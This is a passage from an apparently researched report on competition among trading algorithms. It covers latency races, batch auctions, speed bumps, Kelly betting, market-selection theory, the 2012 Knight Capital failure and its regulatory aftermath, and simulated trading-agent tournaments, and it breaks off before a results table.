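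Revenue in Sweden was similarly concentrated. Baron and colleagues measured concentration with the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of the firms' revenue shares. The index stayed between 0.28 and 0.35 with no clear trend. Three equal firms would give 3 × (1/3)² = 0.33. Firms that were new to a stock were slower, earned less and were more likely to stop trading it.

### Newer evidence

These data are now more than a decade old, and firms have become much faster since. Newer evidence on individual firms is scarce, largely because exchanges' message data is proprietary. *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races* (2025) notes that getting this data may require the use of financial regulations. Its own evidence comes from blockchains, where failed attempts to trade are public. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) has the same problem with the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. Trades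 there often occur within a few microseconds of one another, and races are the leading explanation, but confirming this would require the arrival times of every participant's orders, which the public feed does not include.

Recent studies of whole markets suggest that speed still matters. *A Truckload of Satoshis* (2026) reports that the time between the first and second trades of an arbitrage sequence on the cryptocurrency exchange Binance fell from usually 70 to 80 milliseconds to almost always under 10. Profits per sequence also fell, which the paper interprets as a sign of stronger competition. Slow traders may have dropped out, which would be selection, or the same traders may have improved their software.

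*Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading* (2026) estimates the amount of high-frequency trading in each American stock. Its two measures fell by 2.8% and 4.6% after one exchange introduced a deliberate delay in 2017. So high-frequency trading responds to the value of speed, though only modestly in that case. The study compares stocks, not firms, so it cannot show which firms gained or lost.

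### The regression as a selection gradient

Each coefficient in the Swedish regression is a kind of selection gradient, with revenue in place of reproductive success. Dividing the coefficients by average revenue, about 20,300 kronor a day, puts them on the scale biologists use.

Taken alone, latency in microseconds has a selection differential of −14,020 / 20,300, or about −0.7, which means that the revenue-weighted average firm is 0.7 of a standard deviation faster than the unweighted average. The effect nearly vanishes when the regression includes speed rank. In Sober's terms, there was selection *of* low latency but selection *for* being faster than rivals, so a firm gains nothing by halving its response time if its rivals do the same.

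The gradient is only partial, because the regression covers few of the traits that might matter. It has no variable for a firm's objective, stopping rule, search effort or data quality, and it doesn't control for lasting differences between firms. If firms with open-ended programs also buy the best connections, part of the revenue attributed to speed could come from their programs never stopping. If slower firms search harder and this raises their revenue, the regression understates the value of speed. The measured traits and the month together account for 26% of the variation in revenue. The rest could come from luck, skill or the way the programs pursue their goals.

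Revenue is also not the same as survival, partly because it leaves out costs. Baron and colleagues did, however, find no sign in the public accounts of five trading firms that those with more revenue spent a larger share of it on fixed costs such as equipment and communications. More importantly, a few thousand dollars a day in Stockholm does not determine whether a firm with a worldwide business survives. Alchian's standard for survival is positive profits, so a firm with the median revenue could continue indefinitely if its costs were low enough.

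Message records like London's could at least help detect a stopping rule, because they include a firm's failed attempts as well as its successful ones. After a profitable morning, a program with a daily profit target should send fewer orders, and so lose fewer races as well as win fewer, while a program with no target should keep entering races at the same rate. A researcher who knew each firm's identity and its earnings through the day could look for that difference among equally fast firms, then check whether those that stop early earn less over the year or are more likely to leave the market.

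## What decides the winner when no trader can be faster?

If traders profit by being faster than their rivals, removing differences in speed should change who wins. The outcome then depends on how the exchange handles orders that arrive together. If it still processes them one at a time, chance decides between equally fast firms. If it collects them and trades them at one price, firms compete on price, which favors whoever best estimates what the share is worth. Exchanges have tried versions of both, and the weather has created a similar natural experiment.

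### Six equally fast firms

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) models a market in which every trading firm sees the same news at the same moment. One firm posts a bid and an offer while the others wait. Ordinary investors occasionally arrive and trade at those quotes, each paying half the spread. When news makes a quote outdated, the quoting firm races to cancel it before another firm can trade at the old price. If their messages arrive together, the exchange processes them in random order.

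With six equally fast firms, the quoting firm sends one message to cancel its quote and the other five each send one to trade against it, so the quoting firm loses the race five times in six. With N firms, it loses with probability (N − 1)/N.

Suppose a share is worth $50.00, the quoting firm offers 100 shares at $50.01, and news raises the value to $50.07. Whoever buys at the old price gains six cents a share, or $6. Each of the five waiting firms has a one-in-six chance of that gain, worth $1 on average, while the quoting firm expects to lose 5/6 × $6 = $5. It will accept this only if investors pay it enough. If six investors each trade 100 shares between one such news event and the next, paying a cent a share, the quoting firm collects $6 and keeps $1 on average. Each waiting firm expects to make the same amount, so no firm wants to switch roles.

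The half-spread at which this balance holds satisfies

investor trades per news event × half-spread = price change − half-spread

which here is 6 × 1 cent = 7 cents − 1 cent. The number of firms does not appear, so extra competitors leave the spread where it was. Investors pay the whole $6, and the firms divide it.

Now suppose a faster connection costs each firm 60 cents per news event. With the quotes unchanged, one firm's profit per news event is:

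| | No rival buys speed | All five rivals buy speed |
|---|---|---|
| The firm doesn't buy | $1.00 | $0 |
| The firm buys | $5.40 | $0.40 |

Buying is better in both columns, so all six firms buy, and each ends up with 40 cents instead of a dollar. They are again equally fast, and the quoting firm still loses five races in six. If other firms can join at the same cost, they will do so until ten firms share the $6 and spend all of it on connections.

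A longer search or a stronger preference for profit doesn't improve a program's odds in such a race, just as in the London ones. Having no stopping rule helps a program only by letting it enter more races.

### How a batch auction changes the contest

Budish and colleagues proposed that exchanges replace continuous trading with frequent batch auctions, held, for example, every tenth of a second. The exchange collects sealed orders during each interval, finds the price at which supply meets demand, and executes all trades at that price. A connection that is 100 microseconds faster then helps only with news that breaks in the last 100 microseconds of each interval, which is 0.1% of the time.

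Even then, the faster firms have to outbid one another. In the example, five firms want the 100 shares on offer at $50.01, and each would profit at any price below $50.07. They bid the price up to about $50.07, so the quoting firm sells at fair value and no firm earns the $6 prize.

*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that short intervals between batch auctions leave some room for traders to pick off outdated quotes, while long ones let prices go stale. In a laboratory market, Aldrich and López Vargas (2019) found that, compared with continuous trading, batch auctions led participants to spend less on speed and prey less on outdated quotes, and made trading cost less.

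Everyone in the model knows the share's new value. Real firms have to estimate it, so the firm with the better estimate should earn more. Suppose two programs want the same 100 shares, worth $50.07 each. Each program bids a cent below its estimate, and the exchange sets the price midway between the two bids. The first program always estimates correctly and bids $50.06. The second is four cents too high or too low, equally often, so it bids $50.10 or $50.02. When the second bids high, it wins at $50.08 and loses a cent a share. When it bids low, the first wins at $50.04 and gains three cents a share. Over many auctions, the first program gains an average of 1.5 cents per share auctioned, and the second loses half a cent.

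Traders can also spend more time on computation in a batch auction, because an answer that arrives before the deadline is as good as an instant one. The language model that needed 1.3 seconds in the test by Kang and colleagues would be too slow to win a race, but it could take part in an auction held every five seconds. Competition in trading is therefore probably most likely to select for search effort in batch auctions, if it does so anywhere.

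### Rain between Chicago and New York

*Every cloud has a silver lining* (Shkilko and Sokolov, 2016) studies what happens when the fastest firms briefly lose their speed advantage. In 2011 and 2012, only a small group of firms had access to the microwave links between Chicago and New York, which were about 30% faster than optical cable. Rain and snow disrupt microwaves, so in bad weather these firms had to switch to the cable.

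The study combined records from 83 weather stations with trades in the 100 most active exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of assets that trade like a single share. Heavy precipitation occurred in about a tenth of the 15-minute intervals and lasted 49 minutes on average. The main outcome was price impact, which is how far the price moves in the taker's favour in the 15 seconds after a trade. A high price impact means that takers are trading against quotes just before they would have changed.

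During heavy precipitation, price impact fell by about 7%. Investors paid less to trade, and the number of trades fell. The results held when Shkilko and Sokolov used only precipitation in Ohio, which has relatively few financial firms whose traders' moods the weather could affect. Trading costs in the Chicago futures market, where most of the price signals originate, did not change.

At least part of what the fast takers lost went to investors, since market makers' revenue per trade, after allowing for the price movement, also fell. The data do not identify the traders. Other market makers may have offered better prices, or the microwave firms may have switched from taking quotes to posting them, in which case the same firms may have kept winning in another way.

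In the winter of 2012–13 one microwave company started selling the prices its network carried to anyone for a small fee, and others followed. After that, rain had no detectable effect. Price impact and trading costs were lower that spring than the previous autumn, and this time trading volume rose. This before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than that from two years of scattered storms, but the results agree.

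### Deliberate delays and random queues

Some exchanges deliberately delay orders, using what is called a speed bump. In June 2019 Eurex introduced a three-millisecond delay on orders that would take a quote in French equity options, but not on market makers' changes to their own quotes. An option is a right to buy or sell a share at a set price, so its quotes can become outdated whenever the share price moves. Three milliseconds gives even a fairly slow market maker time to react.

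Le Moign's *Securing Passive Liquidity* (2024) compares Eurex with Euronext, a rival that had no delay and handled about half the trading in these options. The gap between the best bid and offer on Eurex fell by 15.9%, but the spread that traders paid fell by only 0.6%, and volume fell by 5.1%. A rough indicator of high-frequency trading fell on Eurex and rose on Euronext, which suggests that some fast traders moved to Euronext, where speed was still an advantage. But quotes on Euronext also improved, which is hard to explain if the newcomers only traded against other people's outdated quotes. Le Moign suggests that competition there became stronger. Eurex kept the delay and, according to FX News Group's *Eurex to activate Passive Liquidity Protection in EURO STOXX 50 Index Options*, extended it to another major product in October 2022.

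A delay that applies to everyone does much less. The American exchange IEX holds every incoming order for 350 microseconds, which leaves the firms' speed ranking unchanged. Khapko and Zoican tested both kinds of delay in a laboratory market in *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?* (2019). Delaying only the takers reduced participants' spending on speed by 20%, while delaying everyone did not reduce it. On the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha, traders could avoid a random delay of one to three milliseconds by paying a fee and placing orders above a minimum size, so they could buy the advantage directly. Le Moign cites research showing that spreads on the exchange widened.

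Currency platforms tried something closer to an open lottery. Fox Business' *EBS take new step to rein in high-frequency traders* describes how the platform EBS began bundling messages into batches and shuffling their order. Unlike in a batch auction, whoever came first in the shuffled queue still traded at the old price. The change also created a new problem for market makers, which an EBS executive explained in Euromoney's *FX industry divided on randomization*. More takers can join a batch while it is open, and each one lowers the chance that a market maker's cancellation comes first. As in the model, a cancellation succeeds half the time against one taker, but only one time in six against five. EBS solved this by moving cancellations to the front.

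Szalay (2023), in *Has the Randomisation Experiment in FX Succeeded?*, found that the two main platforms were moving in opposite directions after a decade. EBS was shortening its batches from 3–5 milliseconds to 1–3, while Matching planned to extend randomization to another product. Both had lost a lot of volume, largely to private trading between banks and their clients. Profits by firm aren't published, so outsiders can't tell whether randomization changed which firms won.

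### Taiwan's five-second auctions

The Taiwan Stock Exchange made the opposite change on 23 March 2020, when it switched from matching orders in an auction every five seconds to continuous trading. *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) compared the exchange's 100 largest stocks with similar stocks in South Korea. Its main comparison leaves out February to April to limit the influence of the pandemic.

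Average price impact rose from 4.66 basis points (hundredths of a percent) to 8.43. Part of this rise probably had other causes, since the increase relative to the Korean stocks was 36.4%, or about 1.7 basis points. Investors paid 5.1% more to trade, market makers kept 10.9% less per trade after the price had moved, and volume grew. This is roughly the reverse of the rain result. When speed became profitable, money appears to have moved towards fast takers.

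Citadel Securities' *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) compared Taiwan with Hong Kong instead and concluded that continuous trading narrowed spreads. Indriawan and colleagues' estimate is probably better, because they matched individual stocks by size, volume and volatility, and because Citadel Securities is a market maker with an interest in the answer. Both studies found that volume rose. Exchanges earn fees on volume, so they have a reason to prefer continuous trading even if investors pay more.

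Batch auctions have nevertheless grown in Europe, where they run alongside continuous markets. *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (2026) cites an April 2026 document from the European regulator ESMA, which reports that continuous trading on public exchanges declined between 2022 and 2025 while batch auctions and some other forms of trading grew. Traders in Taiwan all had to switch on the same day, but European traders choose where to send each order. A difference between the winners in Europe's two kinds of market might therefore only reflect which traders use each one.

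The best evidence that prediction matters at equal speed comes from Taiwan before it switched to continuous trading, when price impact was 4.66 basis points. A few microseconds hardly mattered in a five-second auction, yet prices still tended to move in the takers' favour after they traded. If the switch added 1.7 basis points, nearly three-quarters of the resulting price impact did not depend on continuous trading. The proportion was similar in London, where Aquilina and colleagues, cited by Indriawan and colleagues, found that races accounted for 33% of the cost of trading with better-informed takers. The other two-thirds came from other sources.

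So information is worth a lot even without a speed race, but it needn't come from harder search. Some takers may forecast better because their programs compute more. Others may have data that their rivals lack, or may know that a large buyer is about to arrive. A big order can also move the price by itself. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know how much computation and what data each trader used, and the Taiwanese records do not even identify the traders.

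### When computing power pays

In *Need for Speed?*, Menkveld and Zoican (2014) give a theoretical reason why effort can be profitable even among equally fast firms. In their model, messages from market makers and "bandits" reach the exchange at the same moment, and chance decides which is processed first. But a market maker can cancel an outdated quote only if it knows there has been news. To find out, it has to scan newswires, order books and the prices of related shares, which takes costly computing power. Because the bandits are always informed, a market maker loses every time if it doesn't monitor and half the time if it does.

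If news would cost the maker $6 ten times an hour, monitoring saves 10 × $6 × ½ = $30 an hour. A maker that pays $10 an hour for monitoring will outperform an equally fast one that doesn't monitor. Competition therefore selects for search effort, but only up to a point. Once a program catches all the relevant news, more computation adds nothing, and a maker that spends $40 an hour on monitoring does worse than one that doesn't monitor.

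The model also connects effort with speed and size. Makers pay for monitoring only when the exchange is fast enough, because on a faster exchange their quotes meet bandits more often relative to ordinary investors. When Nordic exchanges cut their response time from 2.5 to 0.25 milliseconds in February 2010, fast market makers' cost of trading with better-informed takers rose by 2.11 basis points, from 0.39. That fits the model's account of bandits but doesn't test whether monitoring is profitable. Monitoring costs the same whether it protects one quote or two, so a maker that already has a quote in the book can add a second more cheaply than a newcomer can post its first. This advantage earns it a profit even if the newcomer is just as fast and monitors just as closely.

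## Does betting more help an algorithm survive?

Betting more helps an algorithm survive only up to a point, which depends on how good its bets are and how much capital it has. Beyond that point, even an algorithm that forecasts better than the market loses its money.

### How much to stake on a good bet

Suppose a program can repeatedly make an even-money bet that it wins 55% of the time. If it stakes a fraction f of its capital, a win multiplies its capital by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Over many bets about 55% are wins, so the logarithm of its capital grows per bet by an average of

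g(f) = 0.55 ln(1 + f) + 0.45 ln(1 − f)

Growth is fastest where the slope of g is zero. That means 0.55/(1 + f) = 0.45/(1 − f), so f = 0.10. This is the Kelly rule, which for even-money bets comes to staking the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. For programs that start with $1 million and make 1,000 such bets, the results are:

| Stake | Log growth per bet | Median final capital | Average final capital |
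|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0038 | $43 million | $147 million |
| 10% | 0.0050 | $150 million | $21 billion |
| 20% | −0.0001 | $870,000 | $398 trillion |
| 30% | −0.016 | 9 cents | $7 million trillion |

The average keeps rising with the stake because a few wildly improbable winning streaks produce enormous fortunes.

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, derived a betting rule for a gambler who receives the results of baseball games early, over an unreliable wire. Staking everything every time gives the highest expected capital. If the gambler has a 55% chance of winning each even-money bet, expected capital grows by a factor of 1.1 per bet. After ten bets, expected capital is 2.6 times the starting amount, but the chance of having any money left is about one in 395, and a gambler who never stops goes broke with probability one. A gambler who stakes the growth-maximizing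 fraction eventually gets ahead of anyone who stakes a different fixed fraction, and stays ahead.

One of these gamblers maximizes expected capital, and the other maximizes the expected logarithm of capital. Competition between them selects against large stakes, but it doesn't test stopping rules, because neither gambler has a level of capital at which it would stop seeking more.

The rule applies only when winnings can be reinvested. Kelly imagines a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but doesn't let him reinvest his winnings. He should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return. Some high-frequency trading is like this. The London races were worth about £2 each, and a firm that won yesterday can't put its winnings into a bigger race today. The case against large stakes is therefore stronger for firms that hold big positions than for firms that make their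 money from races.

The Kelly rule also depends on knowing the odds. Lillo, Mazzarisi and Tsaknaki (2025), in *Tackling estimation risk in Kelly investing using options*, stress how sensitive the rule is to errors in the estimated probabilities and payoffs. A program that estimates its win rate at 60% when the true rate is 55% will stake 20% of its capital, and that five-point error will eliminate all its growth. Using more computation to improve the estimate may therefore help the program survive more than any change in how much it bets. *Efficient Multivariate Kelly Optimization Reveals Sigmoidal Scaling Laws* (2026) also notes that the rule isn't optimal for every investor, even in the long run.

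### Capital decides which losses are fatal

Now suppose the program always bets $100,000, whatever the firm's capital. A firm with enough capital to absorb n losses in a row has a (0.45/0.55)ⁿ chance of ever going broke. That chance is 67% for a firm with $200,000, 13% for one with $1 million, and about one in 23,000 for one with $5 million. The survivors will mostly be firms that bet a small fraction of their capital, but the fraction is small because they were rich.

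Whether an algorithm survives heavy betting depends on the capital of whoever absorbs its losses. An owner could divide $100 million among 1,000 programs, each of which stakes its whole $100,000 on a separate even-money bet with a 55% chance of winning. Most of the programs would eventually go broke if left alone. But if their results are independent and the owner pools their money after every round, the owner gains about 10% a round and has less than one chance in a thousand of losing money in any given round. Aggressive programs can therefore persist under a cautious owner, as long as they don't all lose at once.

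Paying out profits also affects survival. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) describes a result by Dutta and Radner about firms that maximize the expected value of their dividends, giving less weight to later ones. Such a firm keeps only a limited reserve, so a long enough run of losses bankrupts it. If a firm pays out everything above $2 million and bets $100,000 at a time, twenty straight losses are always enough to bankrupt it, and such a run will eventually happen. A firm that started with $2 million and kept all its profits would have a 98% chance of never failing. The owners of the failed firm may still have done better, since they received the dividends.

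### Why attitude to risk drops out of the survival theorems

Kelly's gambler faces fixed odds, but in a market the odds depend on what everyone else bets, and traders spend some of their wealth instead of reinvesting it. *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (Sandroni, 2000) summarizes what Blume and Easley proved in 1992 for this setting. If all traders save at the same rate, those who maximize the expected logarithm of next period's outcome eventually hold all the wealth, as Kelly's result would suggest. If no trader does this, traders with inaccurate forecasts can outlast more accurate ones.

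Sandroni then let traders choose how much to save. Among equally patient traders, the ones with accurate forecasts now prosper most, whether or not they maximize the logarithm. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended this to complete markets in general, meaning markets in which traders can bet on every possible event. If total wealth is bounded, each trader has a survival index,

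index = ln β − [p ln(p/b) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − b))]

Here β is the trader's patience (the weight on next period's spending relative to today's), p is the true probability of an event and b is the trader's belief about it. The bracket is zero for an accurate belief and grows with the error. A trader whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes, meaning their consumption shrinks towards zero.

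Suppose a coin lands heads 55% of the time, an accurate trader believes the chance is 55%, and an optimist believes it is 60%. In a worked example in Blume and Easley (2008), *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, traders with logarithmic preferences divide their bets in proportion to their beliefs, so the optimist puts 60% on heads and 40% on tails. The ratio of the optimist's wealth to the accurate trader's is multiplied by 60/55 after heads and by 40/45 after tails. The logarithm of this ratio falls by an average of 0.0051 a toss, which is the bracketed term in the formula. If the two start with equal wealth, the optimist typically has 1/172 of the accurate trader's wealth after 1,000 tosses.

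Greater patience can outweigh less accurate beliefs. If β is 0.990 for the accurate trader and 0.996 for the optimist, their indices are −0.0101 and −0.0092, and the accurate trader vanishes.

The formula contains no term for attitude to risk because risk aversion affects only how fast a losing trader's spending falls towards zero. In a complete market, the ratio between two traders' marginal utilities (the value to each of one more dollar of spending) changes over time only with their patience and beliefs. The marginal utility of the trader with the lower index rises without limit relative to the other's. Because total wealth is bounded, the other's can't fall to zero, so the losing trader's own marginal utility must grow without limit, which happens only as spending approaches zero. If marginal utility has to rise 10,000-fold, a trader with logarithmic preferences ends up spending 1/10,000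 as much, while a more risk-averse trader, whose marginal utility is 1/spending², ends up spending 1/100 as much, though the spending of both continues towards zero.

This seems to contradict Kelly, for whom stake size decides the outcome. But the theorems exclude the maximizer of expected wealth, who stakes everything, because they assume that every trader is risk-averse and will do almost anything to avoid having nothing to spend. Among the traders they include, one with a slower-growing portfolio can keep up by saving more. The 1992 theorem ruled this out by fixing the savings rate.

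The good bet also disappears, because an even-money bet with a 55% chance of winning exists only while some traders misprice it. As those traders lose their wealth, the price of a contract that pays a dollar on heads rises from 50 cents to 55, and at that price the Kelly stake is zero.

The result holds only when wealth is bounded. In a growing economy, the shape of a trader's preferences matters again, though Blume and Easley argue that this reflects willingness to postpone spending rather than to take risks, since it would happen even without risk. *Market selection in large economies* (2019) finds that preferences also matter when the market consists of a vast number of tiny traders.

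Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025), in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, apply the theory to learning algorithms. They measure each algorithm's regret, which is how far its growth has fallen short of the best fixed strategy in hindsight. An algorithm survives only if its regret never exceeds a rival's by more than some constant. This standard is harsh because even a tiny average shortfall can be enough to fail it. If an algorithm's shortfall against a rival is half the natural logarithm of the number of bets, then after a million bets it has trailed by only seven millionths per bet but has a thousandth of the rival's wealth.

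In their model, a Bayesian learner starts with a list of possible models of the market and shifts weight towards those that fit. It wins if the correct model is on the list. If every model on the list is slightly wrong, the Bayesian learner vanishes and a learner that assumes less survives. All these algorithms try to maximize growth, so the market selects for how they learn rather than how hard they pursue growth.

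### When nobody can bet against a mistake

Real markets are incomplete, and in incomplete markets accurate traders may not survive. Blume and Easley's 2008 survey gives an example in which an accurate trader and an optimist can invest in only one asset. It doubles their money each period, but the optimist always expects it to triple and therefore saves more. The accurate trader would bet against the tripling, but the market offers no such bet. The two have equal wealth in the first period, and by the tenth the accurate trader has 2.5% of their combined wealth.

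In markets like this, traders' attitudes to risk can affect which of them survive. According to Blume and Easley's 2007 article, Sandroni notes that accurate traders with logarithmic preferences, who are in effect Kelly bettors, still have an advantage. But there is no general rule, and the effect of market structure on survival is poorly understood. Overconfident traders can earn higher average returns by taking more risk, but the 30% bettor shows that a trader with a high average return can still be almost certain to face ruin.

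### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 a program at Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in American listed shares, accidentally bought and sold billions of dollars' worth. According to the American securities regulator's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013), the router that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges still contained code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter had stopped this code from sending more orders once the customer's order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest the old code. In July 2012 a technician installed new software on only seven of the router's eight servers. On the eighth, a signal meant for the new software set off the old code, which kept sending orders after customers' orders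 were complete.

That server kept sending orders no matter how many shares it had already traded. While processing 212 customer orders, the router made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven working servers, which set off the old code there too. After 45 minutes Knight held unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares bought and $3.15 billion in shares sold short. It lost more than $460 million. The following July its parent company merged with the trading firm GETCO.

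The router's objective was to fill an order, and it was supposed to stop when the counter showed that the order was filled. Once the counter was gone, a limit on position size could have contained the damage. The account where the shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to the software that sent orders. Knight did have automatic shutdowns for some strategies of one trading group.

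Knight never chose to bet billions, so its loss isn't evidence of how deliberately large bets perform. It does illustrate why a firm may operate without adequate limits for a long time before suffering a large loss. The SEC found that Knight's controls had been inadequate for more than a year, during which it remained one of the largest firms in the market. If operating without limits raised a firm's growth by one percentage point a year but carried a 2% yearly chance of ruin, 82% of such firms would still be in business after ten years, all of them ahead of otherwise identical cautious rivals. An observer might well conclude that competition favours firms without limits.

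### Limits that the law requires

Knight was already breaking the market access rule, which the SEC had adopted in November 2010. The rule requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to have controls designed to block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital thresholds, for each customer and for the firm as a whole. The controls must also block orders that look erroneous because of their price or size, or because they duplicate earlier ones. The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them. DFIN's *SEC Rule 15c3-5* (2026), a compliance company's guide, describes the same basic duty. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

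The European Union regulates trading algorithms more directly. Its MiFID II directive, which has applied since January 2018, requires firms that trade by algorithm to set trading thresholds and limits and to prevent erroneous orders. A more detailed regulation under the directive requires firms to cap the value and volume of each order and the number of messages they send. Firms also need a "kill" function that can cancel all their outstanding orders at once. After a strategy has executed a preset number of times, the system must switch it off until a designated employee turns it back on.

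These rules limit what we can learn from the markets. If every legal competitor has a position limit, nobody can observe whether firms with limits would lose to firms without them. Firms choose many of their own thresholds, so there is some variation to study, but the thresholds are private. Comparing American brokers before and after 2010 could also help, if anyone could establish which of them had adequate controls before the rule.

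### Would a maximizer choose the same limits?

A patient maximizer would also limit its stakes, because bankruptcy would end its profits. Selection against large stakes is therefore not selection for bounded aims. For example, a bettor who wants as much capital as possible in the long run would follow the Kelly rule and stake 10%. The Swedish firms that held smaller positions relative to their trading also earned more, as we would expect if profit-seeking firms have good reason to control risk.

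When the odds improve, a maximizer's limit loosens but a fixed limit on reach does not, so the fixed limit reduces growth most when opportunities are best. If the chance of winning rises from 55% to 75%, the Kelly stake rises from 10% to 50%, and log growth per bet reaches 0.131, compared with only 0.045 for a program with a fixed 10% cap.

The reply also leaves out the damage to other people. Knight's trades helped move the prices of 37 stocks by more than 10%, which gave some other investors worse prices. The owners of a trading firm don't bear all such costs, so even a patient maximizer may prefer looser limits than regulators want. The SEC's stated reasons for the market access rule include protecting other market participants and the stability of the financial system. Without the rule, competition could weaken the limits that benefit only outsiders.

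None of these rules requires a program to stop once it has made enough money, so if profit targets are rare, regulation isn't the reason. Where profits can be reinvested, a fixed target would be costly. Two firms might each start with $50 million, one stopping each day when it has made $50,000 and the other earning 0.1% a day and reinvesting it. After 2,500 trading days, or about ten years, the firm with the target would have $175 million and the other $608 million. The firm with the target would still be in business, but its share of their combined capital would have fallen from half to 22%.

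## Do the more elaborate trading programs win in simulated markets?

Elaborate trading programs often win in simulated markets when computation takes no time, but simpler programs beat some of them when it does. In both cases, the ranking depends on which other programs are in the market.

Simulations are useful because real firms that compute more also tend to have more capital and better data. A simulated market can give every program the same resources and vary only their trading rules. Most of these markets follow a design that the economist Vernon Smith published in 1962, after trying it on human volunteers. The experimenter gives each trader a limit price, which is the most a buyer may pay or the least a seller may accept. A buyer with a limit of $1.50 who pays $1.10 earns 40 cents. No program has capital to bet, so stake size doesn't affect the results.

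### A tournament won by waiting

In 1990 and 1991 the Santa Fe Institute held a tournament for trading programs. *Characterizing effective trading strategies* (Rust, Miller and Palmer, 1994) compared 30 of the entries. Trading alternated between two steps, according to a student's summary in the archive of the Computing Research Association. In the first, every program could post a bid or an offer. In the second, only the programs with the highest bid and the lowest offer could trade, by accepting each other's price. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009) adds that the organizers paid prizes in proportion to trading profits, so entrants had no reason to write a program that settled for less profit than it could make.

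According to an account on the economics website QuantEcon, the winner was Todd Kaplan, a graduate student at the University of Minnesota. His program stayed out of the bidding while the other programs' quotes moved closer together, then took a good price. This simple rule earned significantly more than programs that forecast prices statistically, calculated optimal bids or learned from experience. The runner-up used a very similar strategy.

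Kaplan's program needed little computation because it bid at the last minute, after its rivals had found a stable price. *Decision-Theoretic Bidding Based on Learned Density Models in Simultaneous, Interacting Auctions* (2011) calls it a parasite for relying on them in this way. The other programs were good at finding that price. Miller, Palmer and Rust (1992) report that trading in the tournament captured nearly 100% of the possible gains.

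A parasitic program that waits for others to post quotes loses its advantage as it spreads. If profitable programs multiplied until only waiting programs remained, none would post quotes early, and they could trade only in a rush at the end. So the tournament shows that a program with low search effort can beat programs with high search effort, but only while enough of the others set prices.

Trading programs that learn poorly can also do worse than ones that don't learn at all. *Use of Markov Chains to Design an Agent Bidding Strategy* (2011) reports Hu and Wellman's finding that traders with an oversimplified learning method often did worse than traders with a simpler competitive strategy. The results depended heavily on the learners' initial beliefs.

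### How the best-known programs choose a price

Later research has mostly compared four programs, whose rules Hanifan and Cartlidge (2020), in *Fools Rush In*, set out side by side. Suppose each is a buyer with a limit of $1.50:

- **ZIC** (1993) bids a random price between one cent and $1.50. The rule takes one line of code.
- **ZIP** (1997) keeps a profit margin and bids that far below its limit, so a margin of 20% means a bid of $1.20. It adjusts the margin slightly as the market moves. If another buyer bids more than $1.20, for example, ZIP cuts its margin and bids higher.
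- **GDX** (2002) uses past quotes and trades to estimate the chance that a seller will accept each price. If a bid of $1.10 has a 50% chance and a bid of $1.20 has a 90% chance, their expected profits are 20 and 27 cents, so $1.20 is better. GDX also allows for what it might earn later, which takes much more computation.
- **AA** (2006) keeps a margin as ZIP does, but also estimates the price at which the market is settling. If that price is $1.00, a buyer with a limit of $1.50 can trade easily, so AA raises its margin. If the price is $1.60, AA cuts its margin to improve its chance of a trade.

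AA stands for "Adaptive Aggressive", where "aggressive" has a third meaning besides the two it already has in this subject. An aggressive AA trader accepts a smaller profit margin for a better chance of trading. When it cuts its margin from 20% to 10%, it has only changed its estimate of how to make a profit, and is pursuing profit no harder than before.

Two even simpler programs serve as benchmarks. SHVR, short for "Shaver", bids one cent more than the best bid in the order book, if its limit allows. GVWY, short for "Giveaway", always bids its full limit.

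In 2001, IBM researchers made headlines by showing that ZIP and a forerunner of GDX outperformed human traders. By 2008 the published ranking was AA first, then GDX, ZIP and ZIC, which seemed to show steady progress through better algorithms. But the tests behind the ranking were small, with about 25,000 market sessions in the main paper on AA, and they mostly used simulators that paused the market while each program calculated its price.

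### Three million sessions with free computation

Dave Cliff of the University of Bristol, who invented ZIP, tested AA on a much larger scale in *Exhaustive Testing of Trader-agents in Realistically Dynamic Continuous Double Auction Markets* (2019). He ran more than 3.4 million sessions with every possible mix of ZIP, ZIC, SHVR and a slightly modified AA. The simulation still did not penalize algorithms for taking longer to compute.

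When the underlying price stayed fixed, as in the older tests, AA earned more than ZIP in contests between the two, provided AA traders were in the majority. When all four programs traded together, the differences in average profit were tiny compared with the variation between sessions. Even ZIC, which bids at random, earned about as much as AA.

Cliff then made the underlying price follow real movements in six assets, including IBM shares, copper and crude oil. Over 1.7 million of these sessions, AA came third, well behind SHVR and ZIP. Slowness can't explain AA's loss, because the simulation didn't penalize it. Cliff's explanation is that AA's designer had, perhaps subconsciously, fitted it to the standard experiment, in which the price rarely moves and all traders receive their orders at once.

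The moving price may not be the only cause. In these sessions Cliff also gave every buyer the same limit price and every seller a limit ten cents below it, whereas the limits in the fixed-price sessions were spread over a wide range. Either way, extra computation helped AA only in the kind of market that fit the assumptions behind its calculations.

### When the market doesn't wait

In *Which Trading Agent is Best?*, Rollins and Cliff (2020) ran the same contests in two simulators. In the first, the market stands still while a program calculates, however long that takes. In the second, the programs run in parallel with equal shares of processor time, and the exchange handles orders as they arrive. A fast program can start on its second order while a slow one is still calculating its first.

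Each market had 20 buyers and 20 sellers, and the underlying price rose and fell in a wave. The researchers varied the mix from one trader of the first type and 19 of the second on each side to the reverse, with 500 sessions for each of the 19 mixes. A program won a session if its traders earned more on average than the other program's. The number of wins was:

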